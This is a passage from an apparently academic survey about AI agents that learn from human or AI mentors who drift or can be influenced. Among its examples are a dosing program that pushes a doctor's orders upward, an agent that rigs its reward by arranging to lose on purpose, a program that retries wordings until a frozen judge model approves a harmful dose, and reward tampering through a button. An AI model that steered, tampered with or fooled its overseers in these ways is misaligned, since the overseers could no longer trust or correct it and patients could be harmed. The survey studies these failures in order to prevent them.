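A memory of one step was enough for this task, because most of the people who changed were reacting to the robot's previous action. This supports assuming that people have a short memory of the robot's actions, but it doesn't show that the effects of those actions fade. In the model, a person who has switched keeps the new mode until the robot moves them again. With α = 0.75, one push from the robot has a 75% chance of changing the person's goal. If the goal changes and the robot only follows instructions after that, the person never changes back. The doctor who repeats 10.5 mg forever behaves the same way.

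Pushing the mentor in the opposite direction erases the influence, though slowly if the mentor is not very adaptable. With α = 0.25, the chance that ten consecutive pushes all fail is 5.6%. But a program would already have to know the right answer to push its mentor back to it.

Real people may be less consistent than the model. Twelve participants had earlier guided the second robot to the better bottle, but 3 of them went back to their own choice in the last of the three trials, leaving 9. Three short trials can't show whether such influence would last for weeks.

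Some reactions depend on more than recent actions. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) models people as learning what a robot's actions lead to by watching it act. A doctor who saw in March that a program handled kidney patients badly might well remember it in December. Her answers would then depend on whether the program had ever made that mistake, and a window of a few days would not include it.

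### At most K changes of policy

A different restriction lets the mentor switch from one input-based policy to another at most K times in the whole run. For example, a doctor might adopt a new guideline, or another doctor might replace her.

If there are N candidate policies, a mentor who never changes has N possible descriptions. With at most K changes in T steps, one has to choose up to K dates and K + 1 policies, so there are at most N^(K+1) · T^K possible sequences. The logarithm of this number is

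(K + 1) ln N + K ln T

For N = 1,000, T = 1,000,000 and K = 3, it is about 69, compared with 6.9 for a mentor who never changes.

This logarithm appears in the bound on the number of mistakes made by the 2024 algorithm of Plaut and colleagues. A mistake is a step on which the agent's action differs from the mentor's. The algorithm limits the number of mistakes by weighting candidate policies according to how well they have matched the mentor's answers. To limit the harm from each mistake, it acts alone only if the mentor has already chosen the same action for a similar input. It also asks the mentor at random with probability p on each step, and the expected number of mistakes is at most 2 ln N / p².

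For a million steps and single-number inputs, the paper's settings give p = 0.1, and the bound is about 1,400 mistakes for a mentor who never changes. If each of the 10³⁰ possible sequences counts as a candidate, the bound for a mentor who changes three times is about 13,800.

Plaut and colleagues do not prove a theorem for changing mentors, so this extension is only a sketch. It seems to work because the proof of their bound on mistakes allows a candidate's errors to depend on the time step in any way. It doesn't matter why the mentor changed, either. Even if the agent's own behaviour caused the change, the sequence that actually occurred is on the list and matches every answer. (No computer could store 10³⁰ weights, so a practical version would have to share weight between policies instead of listing every sequence.)

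However, the limit K has to hold whatever the agent does. Suppose the input is only the blood reading, and the deterministic doctor repeats a dose that the program has raised in increments from 10 mg to 25.5 mg, so her answer to the same reading has changed 31 times. With K = 31, the bound on mistakes is about 130,000, and at about 240 changes it exceeds the number of steps. If the program's mistakes alter the dose, each mistake can cause the next change. A small K is therefore more plausible for a mentor who changes her answers because of a new guideline than for one who keeps reacting to the agent.

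The sketch also ignores any harm from following a doctor whom the program has made worse.

### Old answers after a change

Limiting the number of mistakes isn't enough, because each mistake can do much more harm after the mentor changes their mind. Suppose the doctor prescribes 20 mg for a reading of 7 in March, but only 10 mg from June because of a new warning about the drug. In June, the program gets another reading of 7, treats the March answer as evidence that 20 mg is safe, and gives that dose without asking.

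In the example with a million steps, the program reuses an answer only if the mentor gave it for an input within 0.0001 of the current one. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, meaning that the mentor's action for one input is nearly as good for a similar input. Reusing an answer then raises the risk of catastrophe by at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs. If L is 0.1 and the mentor never changes, 1,400 mistakes add at most 1.4 percentage points to the risk. With three changes and 13,800 mistakes, the limit would be about 14 points, but only if the stored answers stayed as good as new ones. An answer from before a change can lead to certain catastrophe even when the inputs are identical.

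If the doctor has become careless, as in the earlier example, her old answers may be safer. So the program can't tell which answers to trust unless it knows why she changed.

A simple argument shows that one unannounced change can be enough to defeat any agent that rarely asks for help. Suppose a program treats a million patients who all have the same blood reading. At first, dose A is safe and dose B is fatal. From some patient onwards, dose A is fatal and dose B is safe, perhaps because the manufacturer has changed the tablets. The doctor knows about the change and always answers correctly.

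If the program asks 100,000 times and the change comes at a random point, it has a 10% chance of asking about the first patient after the change. Otherwise it almost certainly gives dose A, which had been safe until then, and the patient dies. The chance of a death approaches one as the query rate falls to zero. Avoiding this requires an announcement of the change, a sign of it in the input, or old answers that are only slightly worse than new ones.

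In Plaut and colleagues' model, the consequences of actions can vary over time, but a fixed mentor limits how much they can vary under local generalization. Letting the mentor change removes that limit.

### Forgetting and asking again

If stale answers are harmful but not immediately fatal, the program can reduce the damage by discarding them, but it then has to ask more questions. In the same example, if the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the program needs on the order of 10,000 answers to have one within 0.0001 of every possible input.

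If someone announces each change of mind, the program can discard everything it has learned and start again. Three changes would then add about 30,000 questions to the 100,000 that it asks at random.

If the mentor's changes of mind aren't announced, the program could discard every answer after a fixed time. With a limit of 100,000 steps, it would collect the answers about ten times, asking about 100,000 questions in total, and may still rely on stale answers for up to 100,000 steps after a change. With a limit of 10,000 steps, it might have to ask on almost every step. The query rate goes to zero only if the time limit grows faster than the number of answers the program needs to collect.

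The program could instead use its random questions to detect changes in the mentor's policy. Suppose inputs repeat exactly and the mentor always gives the same answer until her policy changes. A different answer to a repeated input then proves that her policy has changed, and the program can discard all her old answers. With p = 0.1, it makes about nine mistakes on average before it asks on a step where the old and new answers differ. Three changes lead to about 27 mistakes. Raising p to 0.2 reduces the average to four per change but doubles the number of random questions to 200,000.

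Detecting a change in policy is harder when the doctor answers at random, because she may give two different answers to the same question under the same policy. If two inputs are only similar, the right answer may also differ without a change in policy. The program would have to wait for stronger evidence or sometimes discard good answers. These drawbacks are estimates for the example, and no theorem shows that either method keeps the total risk low.

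### Experts who change over time

Research on *learning to defer* studies a related problem, in which a classifier decides whether to answer each case itself or pass it to a human expert. Several papers from 2026 drop the usual assumption that the expert's accuracy never changes.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they identified as healthy, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. If a doctor's judgment can shift that much in one morning, a limit of three changes in a million steps is unrealistic for her.

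Their system uses a recurrent neural network that can take account of when the expert was recently right or wrong. They tested it on sequences of 50 images with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of real annotators. For an annotator whose accuracy fell sharply after step 30, the system reached 93.7% accuracy, against 90.4% for a standard method that ignores time. It still reached 93.3% without feedback on the expert's answers, so most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern of decline. Feedback was more useful when the expert departed from that pattern.

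Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers can't notice when the expert has recovered, and they suggest deferring occasionally to check. The simulated expert's accuracy depended only on the time step, so the experiments do not test whether the system influences the expert.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) proves a regret bound that grows as T^(2/3), even when experts come and go and their accuracy drifts. But these changes follow a schedule fixed before the learner makes any random choices, so the experts can't change in response to what the learner does. The learner must also sometimes try labels and experts at random, which is acceptable for ordinary classification errors but not for fatal ones.

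*Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) gives bounds that grow as √T, even against a benchmark that can choose a different expert on every round. The bounds require the model to predict the experts' performance accurately enough, but they don't include the number of changes, so frequent changes are acceptable if they are predictable.

In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), the system itself causes the change, because the expert's performance depends on cumulative workload. Old cases count as much as recent ones, so the expert does not have bounded memory. But the workload is a single number that describes the whole effect. The system can calculate how each decision changes this number, so it includes it in the state when deciding whether to defer. A dosing program can also count its questions, but it has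 no comparable measure of how far its past doses have shifted a doctor's judgment.

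## Mentors who respond to the agent but settle

A doctor who repeats yesterday's dose carries every past increase forward forever, while a mentor with bounded memory forgets it completely after a few days. Many real mentors probably fall somewhere in between, so that the agent's influence fades gradually. Suppose the doctor in the dose example starts from

10 + k(y − 10)

where y is yesterday's dose and k, between 0 and 1, is the share of yesterday's deviation from 10 mg that she keeps. The program then adds 0.5 mg every day. The dose approaches

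10 + 0.5/(1 − k)

because at that level her daily pull back towards 10 mg cancels the program's addition. It settles at 11 mg if k is 0.5 and at 15 mg if k is 0.9. If k is 1, she repeats yesterday's dose and there is no limit. The dose stays below 25 mg for good only if k is below about 0.967.

Early records may not show which side of that threshold a doctor is on. After 30 days the dose is about 18.8 mg if k is 0.96 and 20.0 mg if k is 0.97. The first dose levels off at 22.5 mg, but the second passes 25 mg on day 76.

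When k is below 1, a guarantee in the agent's own states also limits how far its run can drift from a separate run in which the mentor acts alone. If k is 0.9 and the program exceeds the doctor's order by 0.5 mg every day, the patient ends up on 5 mg more than the doctor would have given alone. This gap can be at most 1/(1 − k) times the largest daily departure, and if the daily departures shrink to zero, the dose returns to 10 mg. When k is 1, the dose may not return to 10 mg even if the departures shrink to zero. For example, a program that adds 0.5/√t mg on day t takes the patient past 25 mg after about eight months.

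The final dose depends as much on the program's behaviour as on the doctor's. If k is 0.93, a program that adds 0.5 mg to her order each day brings the dose to about 17 mg. A program that adds 5% also starts by adding 0.5 mg, but its additions grow with the dose, which ends up at about 31 mg.

### When retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this result for models whose predictions change what they predict. For example, if a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank collects data under its current model, fits the best model to those data, starts using it and repeats the process.

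Write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using it. The data are *ε-sensitive* if, for any two models,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖

Here W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. So similar models must lead to similar data.

The theorem also requires the loss that the bank minimises to curve upwards by at least γ everywhere (*strong convexity*), and its slope to change by at most β times any change in the model or the data (*smoothness*). Under these conditions, if the bank retrains from two different models, the distance between the results is at most εβ/γ times the distance between the originals. If ε is below γ/β, this factor is below 1, so repeated retraining converges to a single model from any starting point. With a factor of 0.9, the distance from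 that model falls to 1% of its initial value within 44 rounds.

The factor εβ/γ corresponds to k. A change in the model changes the data by at most ε times as much, and the change in the data moves the best-fitting model by at most β/γ times the size of that change. As with the program that adds 5%, the factor depends on both reactions.

If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least ½ and 1 when it is lower, so the bank would switch between predicting 1 and 0 forever.

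Perdomo and colleagues also simulated credit scoring with data on 18,357 people. They assumed applicants would adjust three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to get a better score. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the applicants reacted weakly and failed to settle when they reacted strongly. Only one of the sensitivities tested, 0.01, met the theorem's condition.

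The theorem still requires the response to each model to stay fixed, so that the same model leads to the same data whenever the bank uses it. D may therefore depend on the current model but not on earlier ones. A doctor could change her answers with each new version of a program and still meet this condition, but not if her answers also depended on how last year's version behaved.

### Stable and good outcomes

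A model is *performatively stable* if no model has a lower loss on the data it produces when deployed. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the other model would produce. Retraining searches for stable models, which may not be optimal.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. A feature X is either +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε).

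If μ and ε are both 0.2 and X is +1, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts an 83% chance, but heads comes up only 77% of the time. The optimal model's average squared error is still slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188), because its more extreme predictions make the coin more biased and so easier to predict.

Under the theorem's assumptions, any stable model is within 2Lε/γ of any optimal one, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. So if the data react weakly enough to the model, a stable model has nearly the lowest possible loss. This is reassuring only if the loss measures what matters. With k = 0.98, the dose settles at 35 mg, well into the harmful range. The doctor and the program differ by only 0.5 mg there, so a loss that measured their disagreement would be small.

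The theorem doesn't cover irreversible harm either. The predictions of every model used before the process settles affect people. If one of those models causes permanent damage, going back to an earlier model won't bring back the earlier data, so D isn't fixed.

### A supervisor who converges

*On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor* (Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues, 2019) lets the mentor change over time. In *on-policy imitation*, the learner acts, the supervisor names the action she would have chosen in each state the learner visited, and the learner adjusts its policy. Earlier guarantees assumed a fixed supervisor, which is wrong for someone still getting used to a robot's controls.

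Their supervisor follows a state-based rule in each round, but the rule can change between rounds. For every state, her answer in round i may differ from any later answer by at most fᵢ, and fᵢ must go to zero. The loss is the squared difference between the learner's action and hers. Balakrishna and colleagues prove that

regret against the final supervisor ≤ regret against each round's supervisor + 4δ · Σ dᵢ

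where δ is the largest possible distance between two actions and dᵢ is the average distance between her answers in round i and her final answers to the same states.

Suppose δ is 1 and dᵢ is 1/√i. Over 10,000 rounds, the last term adds up to about 794, or about 0.08 per round, and that average falls as the run gets longer. If the mentor's earlier answers always differed from the final ones by 0.1, the term would stay near 0.4 per round.

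The inequality holds whatever caused the supervisor to change, so she may react to the learner as long as her answers settle. A second result compares the learner in each round with the best policy for the states it visits in that round. This result requires the loss to curve strongly enough relative to how much the visited states shift when the learner's policy changes. Perdomo and colleagues' condition involves a similar trade-off.

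Both results measure the learner against the final supervisor's answers in the states the learner itself visits. If the learner has led the supervisor to a worse rule and she keeps to it, the learner can satisfy the guarantee by copying that rule. Balakrishna and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs require only that the supervisor converge, and that good performance also depends on her improving.

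In the dose example, a program trained this way would learn to stop adding 0.5 mg, because every addition counts as an error. The patient's dose would then return to 10 mg if k is below 1, or stay wherever the program's early errors had left it if k = 1.

The supervisor in the experiments was PETS, an algorithm that plans a robot's movements. PETS learned how the robot moves from the learner's data, so the learner could influence it. In two simulated robot-arm tasks and two tasks on a surgical robot, the learner came close to matching both this supervisor and a version of PETS trained on data PETS collected itself. The learner's early mistakes apparently did little harm to its supervisor. No human acted as supervisor, so the experiments don't show whether a person's answers would converge.

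The framework doesn't protect against irreversible harm, because the supervisor labels a state only after the learner has acted in it. It also treats a fatal error like a harmless one if both are equally far from her label. And she has to label every state the learner visits, so her workload doesn't shrink as the learner improves.

### A mentor who is still learning

In Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), the mentor is a human who doesn't yet know which option is best and learns from the results of the agent's actions. In each round, she suggests one of several options based on all past choices and rewards. The agent, a robot, sees her suggestion but not the rewards, and may choose a different option. She then sees the robot's choice and the resulting reward. The robot's choices therefore affect her later suggestions, because they determine which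 options' rewards she sees.

Suppose drug A is known to help 60% of patients, but nobody knows yet that drug B helps 80%. The doctor tries B on the first patient and it fails, which has a 20% chance of happening. She always suggests the drug with the better record, so she switches to A. If the program gives whichever drug she has suggested most often, it soon gives only A, and she never learns that B is better. Chan and colleagues prove that a doctor and program like these have a positive probability of getting stuck permanently.

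They also prove that a different robot can help. It usually follows the most frequent suggestion, but it also tries every option less and less often, without ever stopping. If the human suggests the option with the best record more often than any other, the average regret goes to zero. Each option's rewards don't depend on who chooses it or how often, so the human's estimates approach the truth with enough trials. No similar process corrects the doctor in the dose example, whose starting point comes from the chart.

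A mentor who does badly alone can still be easy to help. Suppose she repeats an option after a success and switches at random after a failure. Alone, she would keep choosing bad options at a constant rate. But the robot can infer from her next suggestion whether the last choice succeeded, so it can do as well as if it saw the rewards itself.

Chan and colleagues trained robots to help several kinds of simulated human choose among four options for 50 rounds. One kind switched options after a failure, and with help its regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without help. For most of the learners, robots that assumed the human already knew the best option did worse than no robot. One learner chose the option with the best record 90% of the time and otherwise chose at random. A robot with the right model of this learner increased the total reward by about 2.1, while a robot that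 assumed the learner already knew the best option reduced it by about 4.0.

In a variant closer to asking for help, the robot had to choose in each round between acting itself and letting the human act. The trained robots tended to start by trying all the options so that the human, in effect their mentor, could learn about them. Then they let her choose for a while, and finally they took over.

*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) extends the model to risk-averse humans and lets the robot observe the rewards.

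None of this covers irreversible harm. The model has no state, so nothing can be permanently lost, and the robot in the positive theorem tries every option infinitely often. If drug B killed one patient in a thousand, trying it infinitely often would almost certainly cause deaths, however rare the trials became. Chan and colleagues list the lack of state and the use of simulated humans as the main limitations of their work.

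### How people judge a learner

All of these results assume something about how a mentor reacts to a learner. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people react at all. Online participants trained a virtual dog to take the shortest route to a goal without walking through certain squares. After each step, they gave feedback from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

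In the first two rounds, some participants saw a bad dog that walked straight through the forbidden squares, some saw an "alright" dog that avoided them but took a detour, and some saw a good dog that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The average feedback on the first step of that round was 9.8 from people who had seen the bad dog, −18.3 for the alright dog and −10.8 for the good dog. Only the bad-dog group differed significantly from the others. So people rewarded or punished the same step depending on what the dog had done before.

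The result from MacGlashan and colleagues contradicts the assumption that feedback depends only on the action and the current state. It doesn't show whether the sensitivity condition holds for people, because the study compared three very different dogs over three short rounds. Testing the condition would require measuring how much the feedback changes after a small change in the learner, and whether the learner's response to that feedback is weaker still.

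Some reactions of this kind are harmless. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people's feedback resembles the *advantage*, the value of an action minus the average value of what the learner currently does. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. Trying the middle one gets feedback of 5 if the learner always takes the worst action, and −5 if it always takes the best. Feedback on the best action falls to zero as the learner adopts it, but the trainer's view of which action is best doesn't change.

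They designed a learning algorithm called COACH for this type of feedback and reported that it converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) later showed that COACH can behave suboptimally with this and two other types of feedback, and proved that a modified version converges for all three.

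A learner can forget what it was taught if its algorithm wrongly assumes that feedback is fixed. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a robot with an older algorithm, TAMER, which treats feedback as a sample of an action's fixed value. They gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, and later a single, weaker reward for the same behaviour. The algorithm then lowered its estimate of the value of staying, and the robot moved away.

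### Endoscopists' unaided performance after using AI

A mentor's skill may change as well as her feedback. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used AI to find polyps performed without it. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

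*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The study compared two sets of examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the centres introduced it and 648 from the three months after. The share of examinations that detected at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

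The study was observational and did not randomly assign endoscopists or patients to AI. According to the review, seasonal variation, a different mix of patients or a longer-term trend could also explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave a similar warning in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no significant loss of skill in a prospective Norwegian trial. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the six experienced endoscopists, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced ones, it was 31.9% before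 AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. The difference between their rates before and after AI was not significant after adjusting for differences between patients.

The two studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after doctors stop using AI.

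But their trial can't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced group, the confidence interval for the odds ratio goes down to 0.76, which corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Some of the less experienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase. Everyone also went through the phases in the same order, so ordinary changes over time could have hidden an effect. Pedersen and colleagues see the same problem in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found no decline in unaided detection.

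### Asking a mentor who is out of practice

The endoscopists kept performing every examination themselves. A mentor whom an agent almost never asks would get far less practice, and under most of the guarantees for agents that ask for help, the query rate goes to zero.

A hypothetical calculation shows the difficulty. Let the doctor's skill range from 0 to 1. Each case she decides herself closes 10% of the gap to full skill, and each case the program decides costs her 0.1% of the skill she has. If she decides a share q of the cases, spread evenly over time, her skill settles at roughly

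0.1q / (0.1q + 0.001(1 − q))

The mentor's skill settles at about 0.92 if she decides one case in ten, 0.50 if she decides one in a hundred and 0.09 if she decides one in a thousand. It settles at any fixed query rate, but the level it settles at goes to zero as the query rate does.

The questions the mentor still gets may also be the hardest, because many of these agents ask mainly about unfamiliar cases. She would then have to judge these cases after losing practice on routine ones.

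Even a small loss of skill can violate what Kosoy's guarantee assumes about the advisor. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee still holds, because its benchmark falls with the mentor's skill, but their pessimistic agent may speed up the decline. If it learns that the mentor has become less reliable, it has less reason to ask for help, so she gets even less practice.

The designer could prevent this by giving up the vanishing query rate. In the example, keeping the doctor's skill at 0.9 means leaving her about 8.3% of all cases. Some of these could be old cases with known outcomes, which would give her practice without putting patients at risk. They would still take up her time, which none of the theorems with a vanishing query rate account for.

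## Limiting what reaches the mentor

A designer can't control whether a mentor's reactions will settle, but can often control what the mentor sees. If the doctor in the dose example never learns what the program did yesterday, she can't use it as the starting point for her answer. A designer can keep this information from her in several ways, but each also withholds something that would help her answer well.

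### Hiding the agent's record

The simplest way is to show the mentor only the present case, not how it arose. Suppose the doctor sees today's blood reading but no past doses. She has no earlier dose to repeat or adjust, so she gives the same answer for the same reading, even if the program has been raising the dose for a month. Her answer therefore depends only on the input, like the mentor's in the 2024 catastrophe model of Plaut and colleagues. The program still affects the readings through the drug, but that model lets inputs depend on past actions.

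However, the doctor no longer sees facts she needs, such as the patient's current dose. Suppose each extra milligram lowers the reading by 0.5, and the target is 5. A patient with a reading of 7 then needs 4 mg more. Someone on 10 mg should get 14 mg, and someone on 18 mg should get 22 mg. A doctor who sees only the reading has to order the same dose for both. If she orders 18 mg, one patient gets 4 mg too much and the other 4 mg too little, and a program that matches her perfectly makes the same errors.

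A milder option is to hide only who chose each dose. The whole-run bounds for the imitator require a demonstrator who ignores this information, and removing names from the chart ensures that the doctor does, unless she can guess them. She usually loses little information, although she can learn more from a dose that a colleague chose after seeing a blood test than from the same dose chosen by the program. But the drift continues, because she still starts from yesterday's dose.

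### A new mentor for each question

A hospital could instead leave the chart complete and send every question to a doctor who has never dealt with the program, so that no doctor becomes careless after a hundred good suggestions. But the program would still influence the doctors through the chart. With the random doctor, the pessimistic agent needed about 93 questions on average to bring the patient to 25.5 mg. The result would be the same if 93 different doctors followed her rule.

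If the doctors come from a stable pool and the program can't affect who answers, the probability of each answer is a fixed function of the chart. That is enough for the pessimistic agent and the imitator, as long as the function is on their lists. Plaut and colleagues assume a single answer for each input, so two doctors who would order 10 mg and 12 mg for the same patient violate their assumption. Kosoy's assumption fails if even one doctor in a hundred might order a dose that does permanent damage. The program can also change the pool itself. If it leaves every doctor in the hospital with less practice, whichever doctor answers will have lost skill.

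Replacing the doctor each time also means nobody follows the patient over time. A doctor who sees the same patient every day might ask why the dose has risen by 15 mg in a month. If the hospital also hides the older entries in the chart, each new doctor sees a single increase of 0.5 mg at most, so nobody can notice the total.

### Answers written in advance

The doctor could also write a protocol before treatment starts, with a dose for every possible reading. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with an agent whose goal is whatever someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change that goal, but it could write its own if the goal were whatever the envelope will contain in an hour.

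A written protocol therefore gives the agent a mentor whose rule can't change during the run. The rule is input-based only if its doses don't depend on earlier doses. The instruction "repeat yesterday's dose" is just as fixed, but the program still determines what yesterday's dose was.

This requires the doctor to foresee every case. With five relevant facts and ten possible values for each, the protocol needs 100,000 entries. It also can't take account of a new warning about the drug unless someone revises it, and a revision lets later events, including the program's behaviour, influence the answers again. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be open to manipulation.

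Her first judgment may also be wrong. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model people whose standards of judgment an AI system can change. Holding the system to a person's initial standards can lead to what they call *reward lock-in*. Suppose a therapy chatbot learns a user's preferences while he approves of his own unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

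Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which of a person's changing judgments should count. They find that each either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many settings the best action is to do nothing. Adding the person's state of mind to the system's input doesn't solve this, because a program could have an exact record of how the doctor's opinion of 20 mg has changed since March and still have no way to choose which opinion to follow.

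### A frozen AI model as mentor

An AI model can also serve as the mentor. If its parameters are frozen and it keeps no memory between questions, it is fixed, so the same input always gives the same answer, or the same probability of each answer if the model samples at random. But the input may contain the agent's record, part of which the agent may have written.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how such a record affects eight language models that score texts from 0 to 5. The models scored the same 20 texts with and without a note that the text was a revision and had previously received a certain score. The researchers picked this earlier score at random from those below the pass mark of 4, so it carried no information about quality.

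The note lowered the average score given by seven of the eight models. GPT-4.1's average score fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points; the drops were 0.71 points and 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The researchers also tested a note that gave a wrong label in a classification task with real industry data. It blocked 48% of error corrections and changed about 10% of correct judgments towards the wrong label.

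Kapetanovic and colleagues found that neither telling the model to disregard the note nor asking it to reason step by step reduced the note's effect on scores, though they tried both on only one combination of model and task. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that reasoning helped more than other remedies but that none removed the effect. Leaving the earlier score out is more reliable, though research on human raters has found that seeing earlier scores sometimes helps when individual ratings are noisy.

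An agent that words its own questions has even more influence. Suppose a frozen model wrongly approves a harmful dose for one wording in a thousand. A program that tries 1,000 independent wordings and acts only on an approval has a 63% chance of getting one. A human doctor would probably become suspicious long before the thousandth. The model doesn't remember the earlier wordings, and giving it a memory of them would again expose it to the agent's record.

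A frozen model also can't learn about a new drug warning. If the hospital replaces it with a newer version, the mentor's policy changes, and the old version's answers may no longer be safe.

### Answers the agent can discover but not change

Armstrong and colleagues define more precisely what it means for an agent to learn something without influencing it. In their model, the agent learns its reward function while it acts. After a complete history h, the learning process gives a probability to each possible reward function R. The process is *uninfluenceable* if these probabilities come only from what h reveals about the environment μ:

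P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over all possible environments. The environment determines which reward function is right, or at least how likely each one is, and the agent's actions affect only how much it finds out.

A weaker condition is that the process is *unriggable*, meaning that from every point in the run, the average reward function the agent expects to learn is the same whichever policy it follows from then on. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

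These definitions can be translated to mentors by replacing the reward function with the mentor's answer. Suppose a program can either hold a patient's dose at 10 mg or raise it to 20 mg, and then asks the doctor which of the two doses to give from now on. Whether it can influence her answer depends on what kind of doctor she might be:

| Possible doctors, all equally likely | Chance of "20 mg" if the program holds the dose | Chance of "20 mg" if it raises the dose | Property |
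|---|---|---|---|
| One always says 10 mg, one always says 20 mg | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Those two, one who repeats the current dose, and one who always chooses the other dose | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Only the one who repeats the current dose | 0% | 100% | Riggable |

In the second row, the program can't make "20 mg" more likely on average. But if the doctor is one of the two who react to the chart, the program's choice still reverses her answer. The condition would also fail if the program could find out which doctor it had before choosing, because it could then steer her answer.

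Armstrong and colleagues show that an agent can exploit an unriggable process. In their example, a coin toss decides whether a chess-playing agent gets its reward when white wins or when black wins. The agent would normally play the side it needs to win, but before the toss it can arrange to be rewarded when its opponent wins instead. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one rewarded, but the agent gains because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

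They also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of environments, that leads to the same average reward functions. This is less useful for a mentor's answers, because the program has to act on one answer at a time. If we apply their construction to the second row of the table, the doctor who always says 20 mg has to stand for 1.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 = 25 mg, a dose that none of the four doctors orders.

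Uninfluenceable answers guarantee much less than the theorems about mentors do. A doctor who always orders 50 mg is uninfluenceable, whether or not that dose is right for the patient. The definition also doesn't limit how often the agent asks or what harm it does before it gets an answer. Whether answers count as uninfluenceable depends on the designer's prior. If the prior excludes the possibility that the doctor repeats the chart, the designer may conclude that the doctor's answers are uninfluenceable even when the real doctor repeats it.

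The doctor in the third row is a fixed mentor, yet the program can choose her answer. A counterfactual question can prevent this, and can make any other learning process uninfluenceable. In the dose example, the program would follow the order the doctor would have given if nobody had ever switched it on. For the doctor who repeats the chart, that is 10 mg, whatever the program has done since. But someone has to work out what would have happened, and the answer may not suit the patient's current condition. If the patient has been taking 20 mg for months, an abrupt return to 10 mg could harm her.

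Armstrong and colleagues tested the counterfactual approach in a small simulation in which an agent can ask either parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. In one version, the agent knows that both would say "doctor". Until it asks, the ordinary learning process treats both careers as equally likely to be right. Banking pays ten times as much, so the agent becomes a banker without asking. It expects a reward of 4.9, but its true reward is −0.1. The counterfactual agent already takes the parent's answer into account and earns 0.9. So an agent can also influence what it learns from a mentor by not asking.

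### Removing the incentive to influence the mentor

If the designer can't stop the agent's actions from influencing the mentor, the agent can at least learn in a way that doesn't reward it for that influence. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) propose that the agent draw two actions independently from its policy on each step. It carries out one, asks the supervisor how much she approves of the other, and learns only from that approval.

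Suppose a program can either treat the patient correctly, which deserves a score of 2, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 3 to any score the program receives on that step. With ordinary learning, pressing the button scores 0 + 3 = 3 and correct treatment scores 2, so the program learns to press the button. With *decoupled approval*, the program may press the button while asking about correct treatment. If it presses the button half the time, whichever action it asks about, the average bonus is 1.5 for both. Correct treatment then scores 3.5 on average and the button 1.5, so the true difference of 2 remains.

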